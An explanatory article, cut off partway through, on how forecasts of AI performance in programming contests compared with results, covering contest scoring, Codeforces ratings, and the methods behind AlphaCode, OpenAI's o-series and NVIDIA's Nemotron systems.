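# Forecasts of AI performance in competitive programming, and how they turned out

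## What do programming contests measure, and what counts as top human level?

In competitive programming, people solve well-specified algorithmic problems in limited time, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests. They practise on websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder. The strongest students meet at yearly finals, the best known being the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for secondary schools and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for universities. AI researchers like to use these contests as tests because grading needs no human judgment and there are records of how thousands of people did on the same problems.

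From 2022 on, users of forecasting sites, panels of experts, laboratory executives and contestants gave dates and odds for AI matching the best humans. Results then improved quickly. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the company's entry at the 2024 IOI placed in the 49th percentile. Two years later, a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models outscored every human contestant on the 2026 problems in an unofficial run, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). Checking the forecasts against such results is tricky because "match the best humans" can mean several things, and the details of scoring determine which.

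### One problem, from statement to verdict

Here is an easy problem, invented as an example. A shop has a list of its profit or loss on each of n days. The task is to find the largest total over one or more consecutive days. There may be up to 200,000 days, and the program must finish within one second. The problem statement includes a sample list, 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, 6, for which the answer is 11, from the last four days.

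The obvious program tries every first day with every last day, keeping a running total as it goes. It is correct, and on the sample it checks 21 runs and prints 11. But 200,000 days contain about 20 billion runs, which take about 20 seconds to check at a billion additions per second.

A faster program goes through the list only once, which takes 200,000 steps instead of 20 billion. For each day, it finds the best total of any run ending that day. This is either that day's number alone or that number plus the best total ending the day before, whichever is larger. On the sample, these totals are 3, −2, 4, 6, 5 and 11, so the answer is 11.

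The contestant submits source code, which the judge compiles and runs on hidden tests. Some tests are small, some are as large as the statement permits, and some are deliberately awkward. If someone writes the fast program but sets the best total to zero at the start, it still gets the sample right. But on a list where every day made a loss, it prints 0 instead of the smallest loss, and the verdict is "wrong answer". The slow program passes the small tests but runs out of time on the big ones.

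In problems at a final, the key observation is much harder to find and can take a strong contestant hours. The demands are otherwise the same, as contestants have limited time to find a method that is fast enough and code it correctly. They don't have to work out what a customer wants or read a large body of someone else's code.

### The contests

The slow program's score depends on the contest. At the IOI, it would probably get some points. The IOI contest rules for 2026 set two competition days, each with three tasks and five hours. Each task is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600, and the organisers split each task into subtasks, which often have tighter limits on the input. If a subtask limited the input to 2,000 days, the slow program would have only two million runs to check and would pass that subtask.

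The worst test result in a subtask normally sets the score for that subtask, so failing one test can lose all of its points. But a contestant may submit up to 50 times per task and keeps the best score on each subtask, even when different programs earned them. In the rules' example, one program scores 30 and 10 on two subtasks, another scores 0 and 40, and the contestant gets 70. The grading system also reports the score on each subtask after every submission.

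All this helps a system that can write thousands of candidate programs, so the limit of 50 submissions per problem matters. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, its 2024 system's score rose from the middle of the field to just above the gold cutoff.

IOI medals depend on how contestants score relative to one another. Under the IOI's *Regulations* (2024), the gold cutoff is the highest score that gives gold to at least one twelfth of contestants. At least a quarter get gold or silver, and at least half get a medal. Contestants must be secondary-school students no older than twenty, which excludes university students and professionals. A country normally sends at most four contestants, so the fifth-best student in a very strong country doesn't compete.

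At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three share one computer for five hours. Ficek and colleagues describe the 2025 edition, which had 12 problems. A team got credit for a problem only if its program passed every hidden test, so our slow program would have received no credit. The number of problems solved decided the ranking, and penalty time broke ties. The penalty for each solved problem was the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong submission. A team that solved a problem at minute 90 after two wrong submissions added 130 minutes. The top four teams won gold, and the fourth had solved nine problems.

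Codeforces holds online rounds for individuals throughout the year, typically lasting two to three hours. Contestants score more points for solving a problem sooner. During the round they see results only on a preliminary set of tests. The full set is run afterwards, so a program that passed the preliminary tests can still fail. The site sorts contestants into divisions by strength and sets harder problems in Division 1.

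AtCoder, a Japanese site, ends its season with the World Tour Finals, which has an algorithm contest and a heuristic contest. Like the events above, the algorithm final has problems with exact solutions, so an answer is right or wrong. The heuristic final poses one optimisation problem with no known perfect answer. A typical problem is planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans, where any legal plan scores and a shorter one scores more. Under the rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the contest runs over two days with an overnight break, and contestants must wait five minutes between submissions. The ranking they see is provisional. Afterwards AtCoder reruns each contestant's last working submission on new inputs, which penalises anyone who tuned a program to the visible ones. That contest included an exhibition match against an OpenAI agent, with an extra prize for a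 human who beat it and came first.

Heuristic and exact contests require overlapping skills, but winning the heuristic final is fairly weak evidence that a contestant can solve a very hard exact problem. A forecast about "AtCoder" or "a programming competition" needs to specify which kind of contest it covers.

### What a Codeforces rating means

A medal records one event. A rating sums up many, and so it became the usual yardstick for AI. Codeforces uses a version of Elo, the system that chess players know. When he introduced it in 2010, MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, explained that the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one contestant will place above the other. For A with rating R_A and B with rating R_B, *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of language models' Codeforces ratings, has the formula as

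$$P(\text{A places above B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

When two contestants have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each has a one-half chance of beating the other. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a paper on rating language models with Elo, explains. An 800-point lead means odds of 100 to 1.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for its model o3. The highest human rating that people quoted at the time was 3985, held by Gennady Korotkevich, who competes as "tourist". The gap is 1,258 points. Divide by 400 to get 3.145, and 10 to that power is about 1,396. The chance that o3 would place above Korotkevich in a given contest is then 1/1,397, or about 0.07%. (OpenAI's paper prints the formula without the "1 +". At a gap this wide the slip makes no visible difference, but for two equal contestants it would turn even odds into a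 certainty.)

The 0.07% figure is rough, because nobody has observed 1,400 contests between contestants that far apart, and o3's rating came from simulated contests, not live ones. But it does show how much room remained above a rating that was higher than nearly every human's on the site.

After each round, Codeforces updates ratings by comparing each contestant's actual place with an expected place, which is one plus the sum of the contestant's chances of losing to each of the others. In an example from a commenter under MikeMirzayanov's post, someone rated 3000 should come first in a field of people rated 1000, but near the middle in a field rated 2999. Finishing above the expected place raises a rating, and finishing below it lowers it. Points from individual problems affect ratings only by determining the order of finish. A very high rating therefore takes strong results over many rounds.

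A model's rating can also be estimated from the difficulty of the problems it solves, and this is easy to confuse with a rating based on its rank among human contestants. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, set so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) used these difficulty ratings to estimate a model's rating from the problems it solved and failed. OpenAI instead ranked its model among the human contestants in each simulated round, so points for speed affected the result. In December 2024 it was far from clear which method had produced o3's rating. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, raoxj (2024) objected that OpenAI had published very little about how it computed the figure.

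### Four bars for human level

Forecasters often wrote "human level" or "beats the best programmers" for any of the bars in this table.

| Bar | Where it stood | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Median contestant | IOI: roughly the bronze cutoff, since about half get a medal | IOI |
| Gold medal | IOI 2024: about 360 of 600 points | OpenAI |
| Gold medal | IOI 2025: 438.3; IOI 2026: 361.12 | Ficek and colleagues |
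| First place in one event | IOI 2026: 498.27 | Ficek and colleagues |
| Highest rating over many events | Codeforces, late May 2026: 3792 | Codeforces |

The gaps between these levels are large. At IOI 2026 the winner finished 137 points above the gold cutoff, more than a whole problem is worth. OpenAI's 2024 entry reached the median with 213 points, far below the gold cutoff. When OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, it scored 395.64, well above the cutoff. In the paper reporting that score, OpenAI acknowledged that the best humans were still much stronger than o3 on Codeforces, where it estimated that an earlier version of the model would rank among the top 200 active participants. The paper's results therefore support a forecast of "gold at the IOI" but not one of "better than any human."

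Finishing first in a contest is also different from having the highest rating. The Nemotron system's 535.4 points beat the top human score at IOI 2026, but they came from one set of six problems, and the humans were school students. On the May 2026 list, the second-placed contestant had a rating of 3647, and by the formula the leader should finish above the second about 70% of the time. Several others are close behind, so the world's highest-rated contestant will lose many contests.

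The top rating also changes over time. In August 2024 MikeMirzayanov congratulated Korotkevich on becoming the first person to reach 4000. By late May 2026 Korotkevich was eighth on the Codeforces list with 3428, and Benq was first. Using 3792 instead of 3985 as the top human's rating in the formula triples a 2727-rated system's chance of winning to about 0.2%, even though the system is the same. A forecast that AI will reach a fixed rating such as 4000 is therefore different from a forecast that it will match whoever is ranked first at the time.

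### Terms for the models

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. This training rewards attempts that succeed, and contest problems suit it because a program either passes the tests or fails. OpenAI calls o1 the first large model of this kind.

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, as opposed to during training. A system can use it to reason for longer or to write many candidate programs. At IOI 2024, OpenAI's system wrote 10,000 candidates for each subtask and then chose which to submit. A reported score is therefore incomplete unless it includes the amount of compute used.

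Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It is a persistent concern in retrospective evaluations, which use past contests, because solutions soon appear online. Live evaluations, run during the contest or before the problems are public, largely avoid it. On Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of past olympiad problems, average accuracy across the models tested falls from 60.78% on the 2024 problems to 52.88% on the 2026 problems. Contamination could explain this drop, but so could harder problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got full marks on the 2026 set although the contest took place after its training data ended.

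### How to read the forecasts

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, users answer a "when" question by assigning probabilities to a range of dates, and the site combines their answers into a community prediction. Suppose the median is 2028 and the quartiles are 2026 and 2033 (these numbers are invented). The group then sees a 50% chance that the event happens before 2028, a 25% chance that it happens before 2026, and a 25% chance that it happens after 2033 or never. If it happens in 2025, the median was three years too late, but the group had considered 2025 possible, which a reader can't tell from the median alone.

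Forecasters answer yes-or-no questions with probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because one in five such events should happen. Judging the forecaster requires many questions and a scoring rule that rewards confidence only when it turns out right.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question. For a contest question, they may require an official entry or accept a company's own retrospective run, and they may or may not limit submissions. The IOI did not supervise the Nemotron run, and the score does not appear in the official rankings, so the run would count under some wordings of "an AI wins the IOI" but not others.

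On a play-money market, such as most of those on the site Manifold, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays 100 units sells for 72, people usually read the price as a 72% probability, and anyone who believes the true figure is 85% has a reason to buy. Traders who are wrong lose only play money and standing. In April 2025, the price of "4000+" for the end of 2025 was 72 on the market *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*. The market's creator promised to accept any reliable source, even for a model that the public could not use. Under that wording, a laboratory's announcement of a simulated rating would apparently have been enough, even if no AI had ever entered a live round.

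## What did forecasters expect before reasoning models?

Most forecasts from 2022 to 2024 started from the performance of AlphaCode, a system that wrote programs to solve Codeforces problems. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced it in February 2022 and estimated that it did about as well as the median contestant. Earlier language models had solved only a few percent of such problems.

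### How AlphaCode picked ten programs out of a million

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generated up to a million programs for each new problem and discarded nearly all of them. The researchers first trained language models on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on about 13,000 programming problems with people's correct and incorrect solutions. Variety was important because nearly all the generated programs would be wrong. The system wrote half of them in Python and half in C++, and the researchers put random topic tags and difficulty ratings into the prompt to get different approaches.

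Contestants lose points for wrong submissions, so Li and colleagues limited the system to ten submissions per problem. To choose them, the system ran every program on the sample tests in the problem statement and discarded the ones that failed. This removed about 99% of the programs, leaving around 10,000 out of a million. On about one problem in ten, no program passed.

A flawed program can pass the sample, as the one that started its best total at zero did in the previous section's shop problem. The researchers therefore trained another model to generate extra test inputs. This model didn't supply the correct answers, but the system could still run the programs that had passed the sample on these inputs and group those whose outputs agreed.

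Suppose one invented input is −4, −2, −7. Correct programs print −2 and the flawed one prints 0, so they end up in different clusters. The system submitted one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on. This worked best in the researchers' tests, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. But on a list this short, the slow program from the previous section also prints −2, so it ends up in the same cluster as the fast one, and the system might submit it instead.

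With a million programs per problem, the best version solved 34.2% of a set of problems published after its training data. Without clustering, the figure was 31.8%.

### What "median competitor" meant

Li and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, which put it slightly below the middle. That share ranged from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. The average also depended on how quickly the researchers assumed AlphaCode could submit. It would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the largest possible penalty.

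Li and colleagues also estimated that the system had a Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months, although it beat about 46% of the people in a typical contest. They suspect that stronger contestants enter more often, which would make the field in any one contest stronger than the list of users. A forecast of AI's "percentile" on Codeforces could refer to either measure.

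Neither group is typical of programmers in general, since people choose to enter these contests. Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, called the system an astonishing accomplishment but objected to a headline that described it as matching an average human programmer, which he noted DeepMind had not claimed. DeepMind's original announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), described the result as "far from winning competitions", which understated the gap. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 1238 has about a one in seven million chance of placing above someone rated 3985, the human record that people later compared with o3.

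### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) found that the new system solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent contests within ten attempts, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. The company estimated that this would place it at the 85th percentile of participants on average and above 99.5% of them in its two best contests.

AlphaCode 2 still wrote up to a million programs per problem, filtered them and clustered those that remained. The main changes were a stronger underlying model (Gemini Pro) and a scoring model that estimated how likely each program was to be correct. It kept the ten largest clusters and submitted the highest-scoring program from each.

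The 85th percentile is also a simulated figure, which assumes that the system worked through the problems from easiest to hardest and finished the last one at the two-hour mark. Some of the contests were the easier Division 2 rounds. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the system needed a lot of trial and error, cost too much to run at scale, and still fell well short of reliably matching the best human coders.

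### Forecasts of a win or a gold medal

Forecasters gave AI almost no chance of winning a contest outright in 2023 or 2024. The 186 people who answered Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* put the probability at 1%, and the question resolved No. The 489 who answered RyanBeck's (2024) *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* put it at 0.8%, and that question also resolved No. There was little disagreement, and Metaculus' page for the question gives a range of 0.1% to 1%.

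RyanBeck's question was part of Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), which had 37 questions and $2,500 in prizes and grew out of the yearly predictions that the blogger Scott Alexander used to publish. The prizes probably help explain why so many people answered. But the answers are little guide to what forecasters expected in the longer term, because someone who expected an AI to win in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2050 could both have said 1% for 2024.

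A question about dates is more informative here. Metaculus opened one on 13 September 2022: *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)?* Far fewer people answered it. On 21 December 2024, Metaculus showed 40 forecasters and a median of 25 February 2026, with quartiles of 26 March 2025 and 4 October 2027. The IOI is held each summer, so the median implies about even odds that an AI would win gold by the 2025 olympiad.

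By that point OpenAI had released o1 and announced o3, so the median already reflected news about reasoning models. It presumably dates from after 2023, so I don't treat it as what forecasters expected in 2022 or 2023.

 Even the December figure turned out to be too late, as the question eventually resolved to 3 February 2025.

A Manifold market gives a better idea of what people thought before o1. The user jack ran *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI (competitive programming contest) before 2025?* and tied its outcome to the Metaculus question. The AI could use unlimited computing power within the human time limit, but otherwise had to compete under conditions like those for human contestants. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, a commenter mentioned a price of about 40%. Around the time of the $5 million AIMO prize for AI in olympiad mathematics, someone bought at 12%. On 20 September 2024,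 about a week after OpenAI released o1, the price was 29%.

It's hard to infer a trend from these prices because so few people were trading. The 29% came from a version of the market with cash prizes and seven traders. Earlier, a trader called L explained a "huge spike" in the price by saying they had just discovered the market and had strong opinions.

Also on 20 September, *Will AI outcompete best humans in competitive programming before the end of 2024?* stood at 7% with 28 traders. A related market, on beating the best humans at any one contest of the IOI, ICPC or Codeforces before 2025, stood at 14%. The order makes sense, since gold is easier than first place, and first place in one contest is easier than being the best in general. But 7% is hard to reconcile with the 0.8% that Metaculus users gave for winning even one Codeforces contest that year. Part of the gap may come from the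 market's wording, which was about whether anyone would "provide evidence" of beating the best humans. A company could perhaps do that without entering a public round. Traders also had little reason to correct the price, since betting against a 7% outcome ties up 93 units of play money to earn 7.

Olympiad mathematics attracted more forecasters. In October 2024, 281 people had answered Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?*, with a median of July 2026 and quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028. Some individuals had given numbers much earlier. In the same month as AlphaCode's announcement, Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out predictions that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom work on AI safety, had made about the mathematics olympiad. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem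 at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He had revised his guess significantly after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. For a gold medal he suggested 8%, in a remark quoted on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*

### Forecasts of scores and percentiles

Metaculus also asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. The questions covered each year from 2022 to 2025 and used the score on the introductory level with one attempt per problem. Li and colleagues list a score of 4.14% on that level for Codex, an earlier OpenAI model.

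For 2022, six forecasters had a median of 11.9%, with quartiles of 6.5% and 19.5%. The result was 7.08%, so progress was slower than they expected. For 2023, seven forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 42.5%, with quartiles of 32.9% and 54.6%. The best score rose by 47 percentage points that year to 54.5%, just below the upper quartile. Both results fell within the middle half of the forecast. For the two remaining years, the Metaculus medians were 73.4% and 84.2%.

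APPS scores are doubtful, though. Li and colleagues checked by hand one program for each of 50 APPS problems that one of their models had apparently solved. They found that 60% of the programs were wrong and had passed only because the tests were weak.

On 18 June 2021, before AlphaCode, Metaculus asked a harder question about when an AI would get more than 80% of competition-level problems right at the first attempt. As late as February 2025, the median of 138 forecasters was 18 March 2027, with quartiles in June 2025 and February 2030. The first-attempt condition is demanding, since AlphaCode 2 solved 43% even with ten tries.

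Traders in Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* predicted what percentage of people on Codeforces would have a lower rating than the best AI at the end of each year. The market had only 11 traders. In April 2025, after reasoning models had arrived, its prices corresponded to the 82nd percentile for 2024 and the 98.2nd for 2025.

The market's rules may explain why the figure for 2024 looks low next to AlphaCode 2's 85th percentile, and even next to the first AlphaCode, which had a higher rating than 72% of active users. The market limited the AI to $80 of resources per contest, specifically to exclude AlphaCode's method of writing programs in bulk, and required an automated agent that submitted its own solutions. When a commenter pointed out that AI often did almost perfectly on old problems and got none of the new ones right, the reply was that ideally only real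 participation should count.

### Why some people expected slow progress

AlphaCode's results gave a good reason to expect slow progress. Its best model solved 21.0% of problems when it wrote a thousand programs for each, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase therefore added at most 5.6 points. At that rate, reaching 80% would take at least nine more tenfold increases, or about a quadrillion programs per problem. No one could afford that, and Li and colleagues warned that the costs "quickly become prohibitive".

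Larger language models didn't obviously help either. On jack's market, a trader called jonsimon took GPT-4's failure to improve on GPT-3.5 at Codeforces as a "definite reason" to lower the odds. He also argued that AI had become superhuman only in closed domains, where a system can generate unlimited good training data by playing against itself, and that programming wasn't really such a domain. This argument was reasonable in 2023, but its weakness is that an automatic judge can check whether a system's program works, even without an opponent.

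Some contestants doubted that the systems were solving problems. A commenter on a Codeforces post by Proboscis_Monkey claimed that AlphaCode 2 searched a database of 30 million solutions for one that fitted. The commenter seems to have misread Google DeepMind's report, in which the 30 million programs are training data. For the first AlphaCode, Li and colleagues had tested copying whole solutions from the training set, which solved none of the new problems.

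### Why others expected fast progress

Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, said in DeepMind's announcement that AlphaCode had exceeded his expectations. He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm, which he considered the hardest part. Una_Shem, who posted the news on Codeforces, recalled Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue in 1997 and wondered if a match between AI and the competitor tourist might be near. One reply asked how an AI that didn't know the language it was writing in could beat tourist.

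Alexander Kruel made a more specific case in a comment on Aaronson's *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. AlphaCode's largest model had 41 billion parameters and wasn't fully trained, while language models with 280 billion already existed. He suggested that larger models might learn far more from the same data. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which reached top human level at Go within days, while its predecessor had needed months.

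Li and colleagues' results support only part of this. They did stop training their 41-billion-parameter model early for lack of resources, but it solved only slightly more problems than their 9-billion-parameter model, 31.8% against 30.1% with a million programs each. However, they also found that better models gained more from each tenfold increase in sampling, so a better model could need vastly fewer samples to match a weaker one.

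AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 programs per problem to match what the first AlphaCode had done with a million, a 10,000-fold gain in less than two years. Anyone who had extrapolated only from how much sampling was needed would have missed this gain. But AlphaCode 2's solve rate also rose only slowly with the number of programs, and its best result still took a million per problem.

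## How did AI systems reach gold-medal level?

AlphaCode wrote each program more or less directly from the problem statement and made up for the failures by generating many programs. A reasoning model can use its long chain of thought to split the problem into parts, catch a mistake and switch to another method before it writes the final program. Reinforcement learning made these long attempts effective, and extrapolations from AlphaCode's million samples did not account for it.

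### Learning from pass and fail

Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA describe one such training run in detail. Given the shop problem from the first section, the model would produce 16 separate attempts, each a chain of thought followed by a C++ program. A computer would compile the programs and run them on the tests. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so the slow program and the one that prints 0 for a list of losses would both get no reward.

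The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the other 15. If r_i is the reward of attempt i, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. Each pass has an advantage of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and each failure has 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27. (This leaves out a step that rescales the rewards within the group.) Training then makes the text of the passing attempts more likely and the text of the failing ones less likely, including the chain of thought in each. Over thousands of attempts, this strengthens reasoning habits that tend to lead to a pass, such as trying a formula on a small case first, even though nobody grades the reasoning itself.

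If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Contest archives are a good source because their problems range from trivial to nearly impossible and come with tests.

Reinforcement learning on programming problems needs reliable tests. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems but found only 4,000 with tests reliable enough to use, and they then dropped several hundred more that took over five minutes to check. The reward also doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong, because it is a single 0 given at the end of an attempt that can run to 255,000 tokens (fragments of words).

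### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI describes how it trains its models only in outline. But *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives results for several of them in simulations of 12 Codeforces contests. The contests ran from December 2023 to August 2024, after the cutoff for o3's training data.

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary language model | 808 | 11th |
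| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with more training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for the 865-point rise in Elo rating from GPT-4o to o1. By the Elo formula, a gap of that size gives o1 odds of about 145 to 1 of placing higher than GPT-4o.

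The three rows for o1-ioi show the separate gains from two kinds of specialisation: further training and a strategy for selecting programs. OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, which added 134 points. Discarding programs that failed the sample tests added another 285. This was the largest gain, and it came from the oldest and simplest technique, which AlphaCode had also used. The more elaborate parts of the selection strategy added 122.

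### What o1-ioi did at the 2024 olympiad

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the IOI, and a member of the olympiad's technical committee hosted a portal where the model could submit solutions under the same conditions as the contestants.

The system treated each subtask as a separate problem, using a version of the statement that left out the other subtasks. It generated thousands of programs and then needed inputs to compare them on. The model wrote some programs that produced random inputs and others that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. An input was valid if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it. The system collected 256 valid inputs per subtask and clustered programs that gave identical outputs on them, much as AlphaCode had.

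However, it ranked the clusters differently. A separate model trained to judge quality scored each program, and points were deducted for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the sample tests. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for every submission the system had already made from that cluster, so a promising cluster that kept failing would move down the list. OpenAI tuned the size of the penalties by simulating the whole process on problems from earlier olympiads.

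The system started with the hardest subtasks and rotated among them. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could use that solution's answers to reject candidates for a harder one. In the shop problem, suppose the slow program has earned full marks on a subtask with at most 2,000 days. Any candidate for the full problem should agree with it on short lists. For −4, −2, −7 the slow program prints −2 and the flawed fast one prints 0, so the system can reject the fast one without using a submission.

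With this strategy, the system scored 213 points. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the strategy added 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and did not use the strategy, the score was 362.14. The model had therefore written programs worth another 149 points that the strategy did not select.

### What o3 did without the strategy

For o3, OpenAI dropped the separate subtasks, the clusters and the penalties. For each problem, the model received the whole problem and made 1,024 attempts, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64 on the same six problems. OpenAI ran this test after the olympiad, using a later version of o3 than the one that earned the Codeforces rating. But it reports that this version's training data ended before the olympiad and that a search found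 none of the problems in the data.

o3 reached this level partly by doing some of the checking during its own reasoning. When it was hard to tell whether a program was correct, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small random inputs, and compared the answers. The slow program served the same purpose as in the shop example, but no engineer had built this check into the system. OpenAI says the habit emerged from reinforcement learning, which is plausible because a model's attempts pass more often when it catches its own bugs.

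The paper presents o3 as evidence that training alone can replace hand-designed strategies. I think that's right about the olympiad-specific strategies, but o3 still had a good deal of help. For its Codeforces rating, it made 1,162 attempts at each problem, and a trained scoring model chose the ten to submit. On each of two problems, only six attempts were correct, yet the scoring model included a correct one in its ten. Ten random picks would have done so only about 5% of the time. On several other problems where correct programs were about as rare, it chose none of the correct ones.

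OpenAI also changed two things at once between o1-ioi and o3. It gave o3 much more reinforcement learning and removed the selection strategy. The result is good evidence that a better model can make up for the loss of a clever selection method. But OpenAI doesn't report how o3 would have done with the strategy, so the result doesn't show that selection had stopped being useful.

OpenAI's breakdown by problem also suggests that different problems were hard for o3 than for human contestants. The model solved a problem with a difficulty of 3400 in 143 of its 1,162 attempts, but solved one with a difficulty of 2000 only once.

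### Gold with a model anyone can download

The public couldn't inspect o3, and OpenAI gave few details of the method behind the gold-level score it reported at the 2025 olympiad. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same result with a published method and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download and run. They focused entirely on test-time compute and didn't modify the model.

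GenCluster's first steps were much like o1-ioi's. It generated 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks of IOI 2025 and clustered them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs. It then ranked the clusters in a tournament, using the program with the longest chain of thought to represent each cluster in ten matches against random opponents. In each match, gpt-oss-120b read both programs and judged which was better. GenCluster made its 50 submissions per problem starting with the clusters that had the most wins.

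GenCluster scored 446.75, about eight points above the gold cutoff of 438.3. That is a small margin for a single run, so it is more informative to compare GenCluster with other ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs.

| How the system chose its submissions | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest chains of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common overall | 314.22 |
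| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest chain of thought from each cluster | 446.75 |

AlphaCode had submitted programs from its largest clusters first, but here that method did no better than choosing at random. Samadi and colleagues suggest that cluster size is a poor guide on olympiad problems because correct programs are so rare. Picking the programs with the longest chains of thought, which is close to what OpenAI did with o3, did worse than random choice, but it helped a lot when used only within a cluster. A long chain of thought can mean careful work or that the model is making no progress, and comparing only programs that behave alike may remove some of the cases where it is making no progress.

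Selecting among a model's programs helps only if at least one of them is correct. Samadi and colleagues also tested three other open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, and none would have reached gold with 5,000 programs per subtask, even if the system could have submitted every one.

The method also required a lot of compute. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, and the tournament took about another 7.3 billion.

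### Using the judge's feedback

Human contestants can change their approach when they see their subtask scores. GenCluster used its scores mainly to stop working on a subtask once it had solved it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a system that made more use of this feedback, showing the model its earlier submissions and the judge's verdicts in each new round of 40 candidates. With a model of only 30 billion parameters, the system scored 439.28 on IOI 2025 within 2,000 generations, and a score of 507.66 was possible within 5,000.

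GenCorrect, Ficek and colleagues' method, divides the 50 submissions into five rounds of ten. In the first round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The system then picks ten whose code differs as much as possible, using only a rough measure of quality, and submits them.

Suppose the best of these programs earn full marks on the first subtask and nothing on the second. The next prompt contains the best score so far on each subtask and a few of the earlier programs. The system chooses some that cover the solved subtasks and others that address the unsolved ones. The prompt also includes an instruction to pick one unsolved subtask and concentrate on it. The model may borrow from the earlier programs or ignore them. It then writes another 200 programs, and the process repeats.

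That comes to about 6,000 programs over the six problems, compared with 195,000 for GenCluster, although the underlying models differ. On IOI 2025, the smaller of NVIDIA's two models averaged 360.6 points after the first round and 468.2 after the fifth. The larger model's average rose from 343.9 to 502.0, so it seems to have made better use of the feedback.

At the ICPC World Finals, a judge reveals only whether a program is correct. The smaller model's average there rose from 8.6 problems solved to 9.4 and the larger model's from 9.0 to 9.6, but both soon stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suspect that a pass or fail result gives the models too little information to improve further.

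### How much each step added

Ficek and colleagues measured the smaller model after every stage, giving a rare breakdown of where a gold-level score came from. The model they started with scored 130 points on IOI 2025 with a single attempt at each problem. Fine-tuning raised this to 280, reinforcement learning to 291, and GenCorrect to 468.

During fine-tuning, NVIDIA's model learned to reproduce 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some of these solutions were improvements on an earlier attempt.

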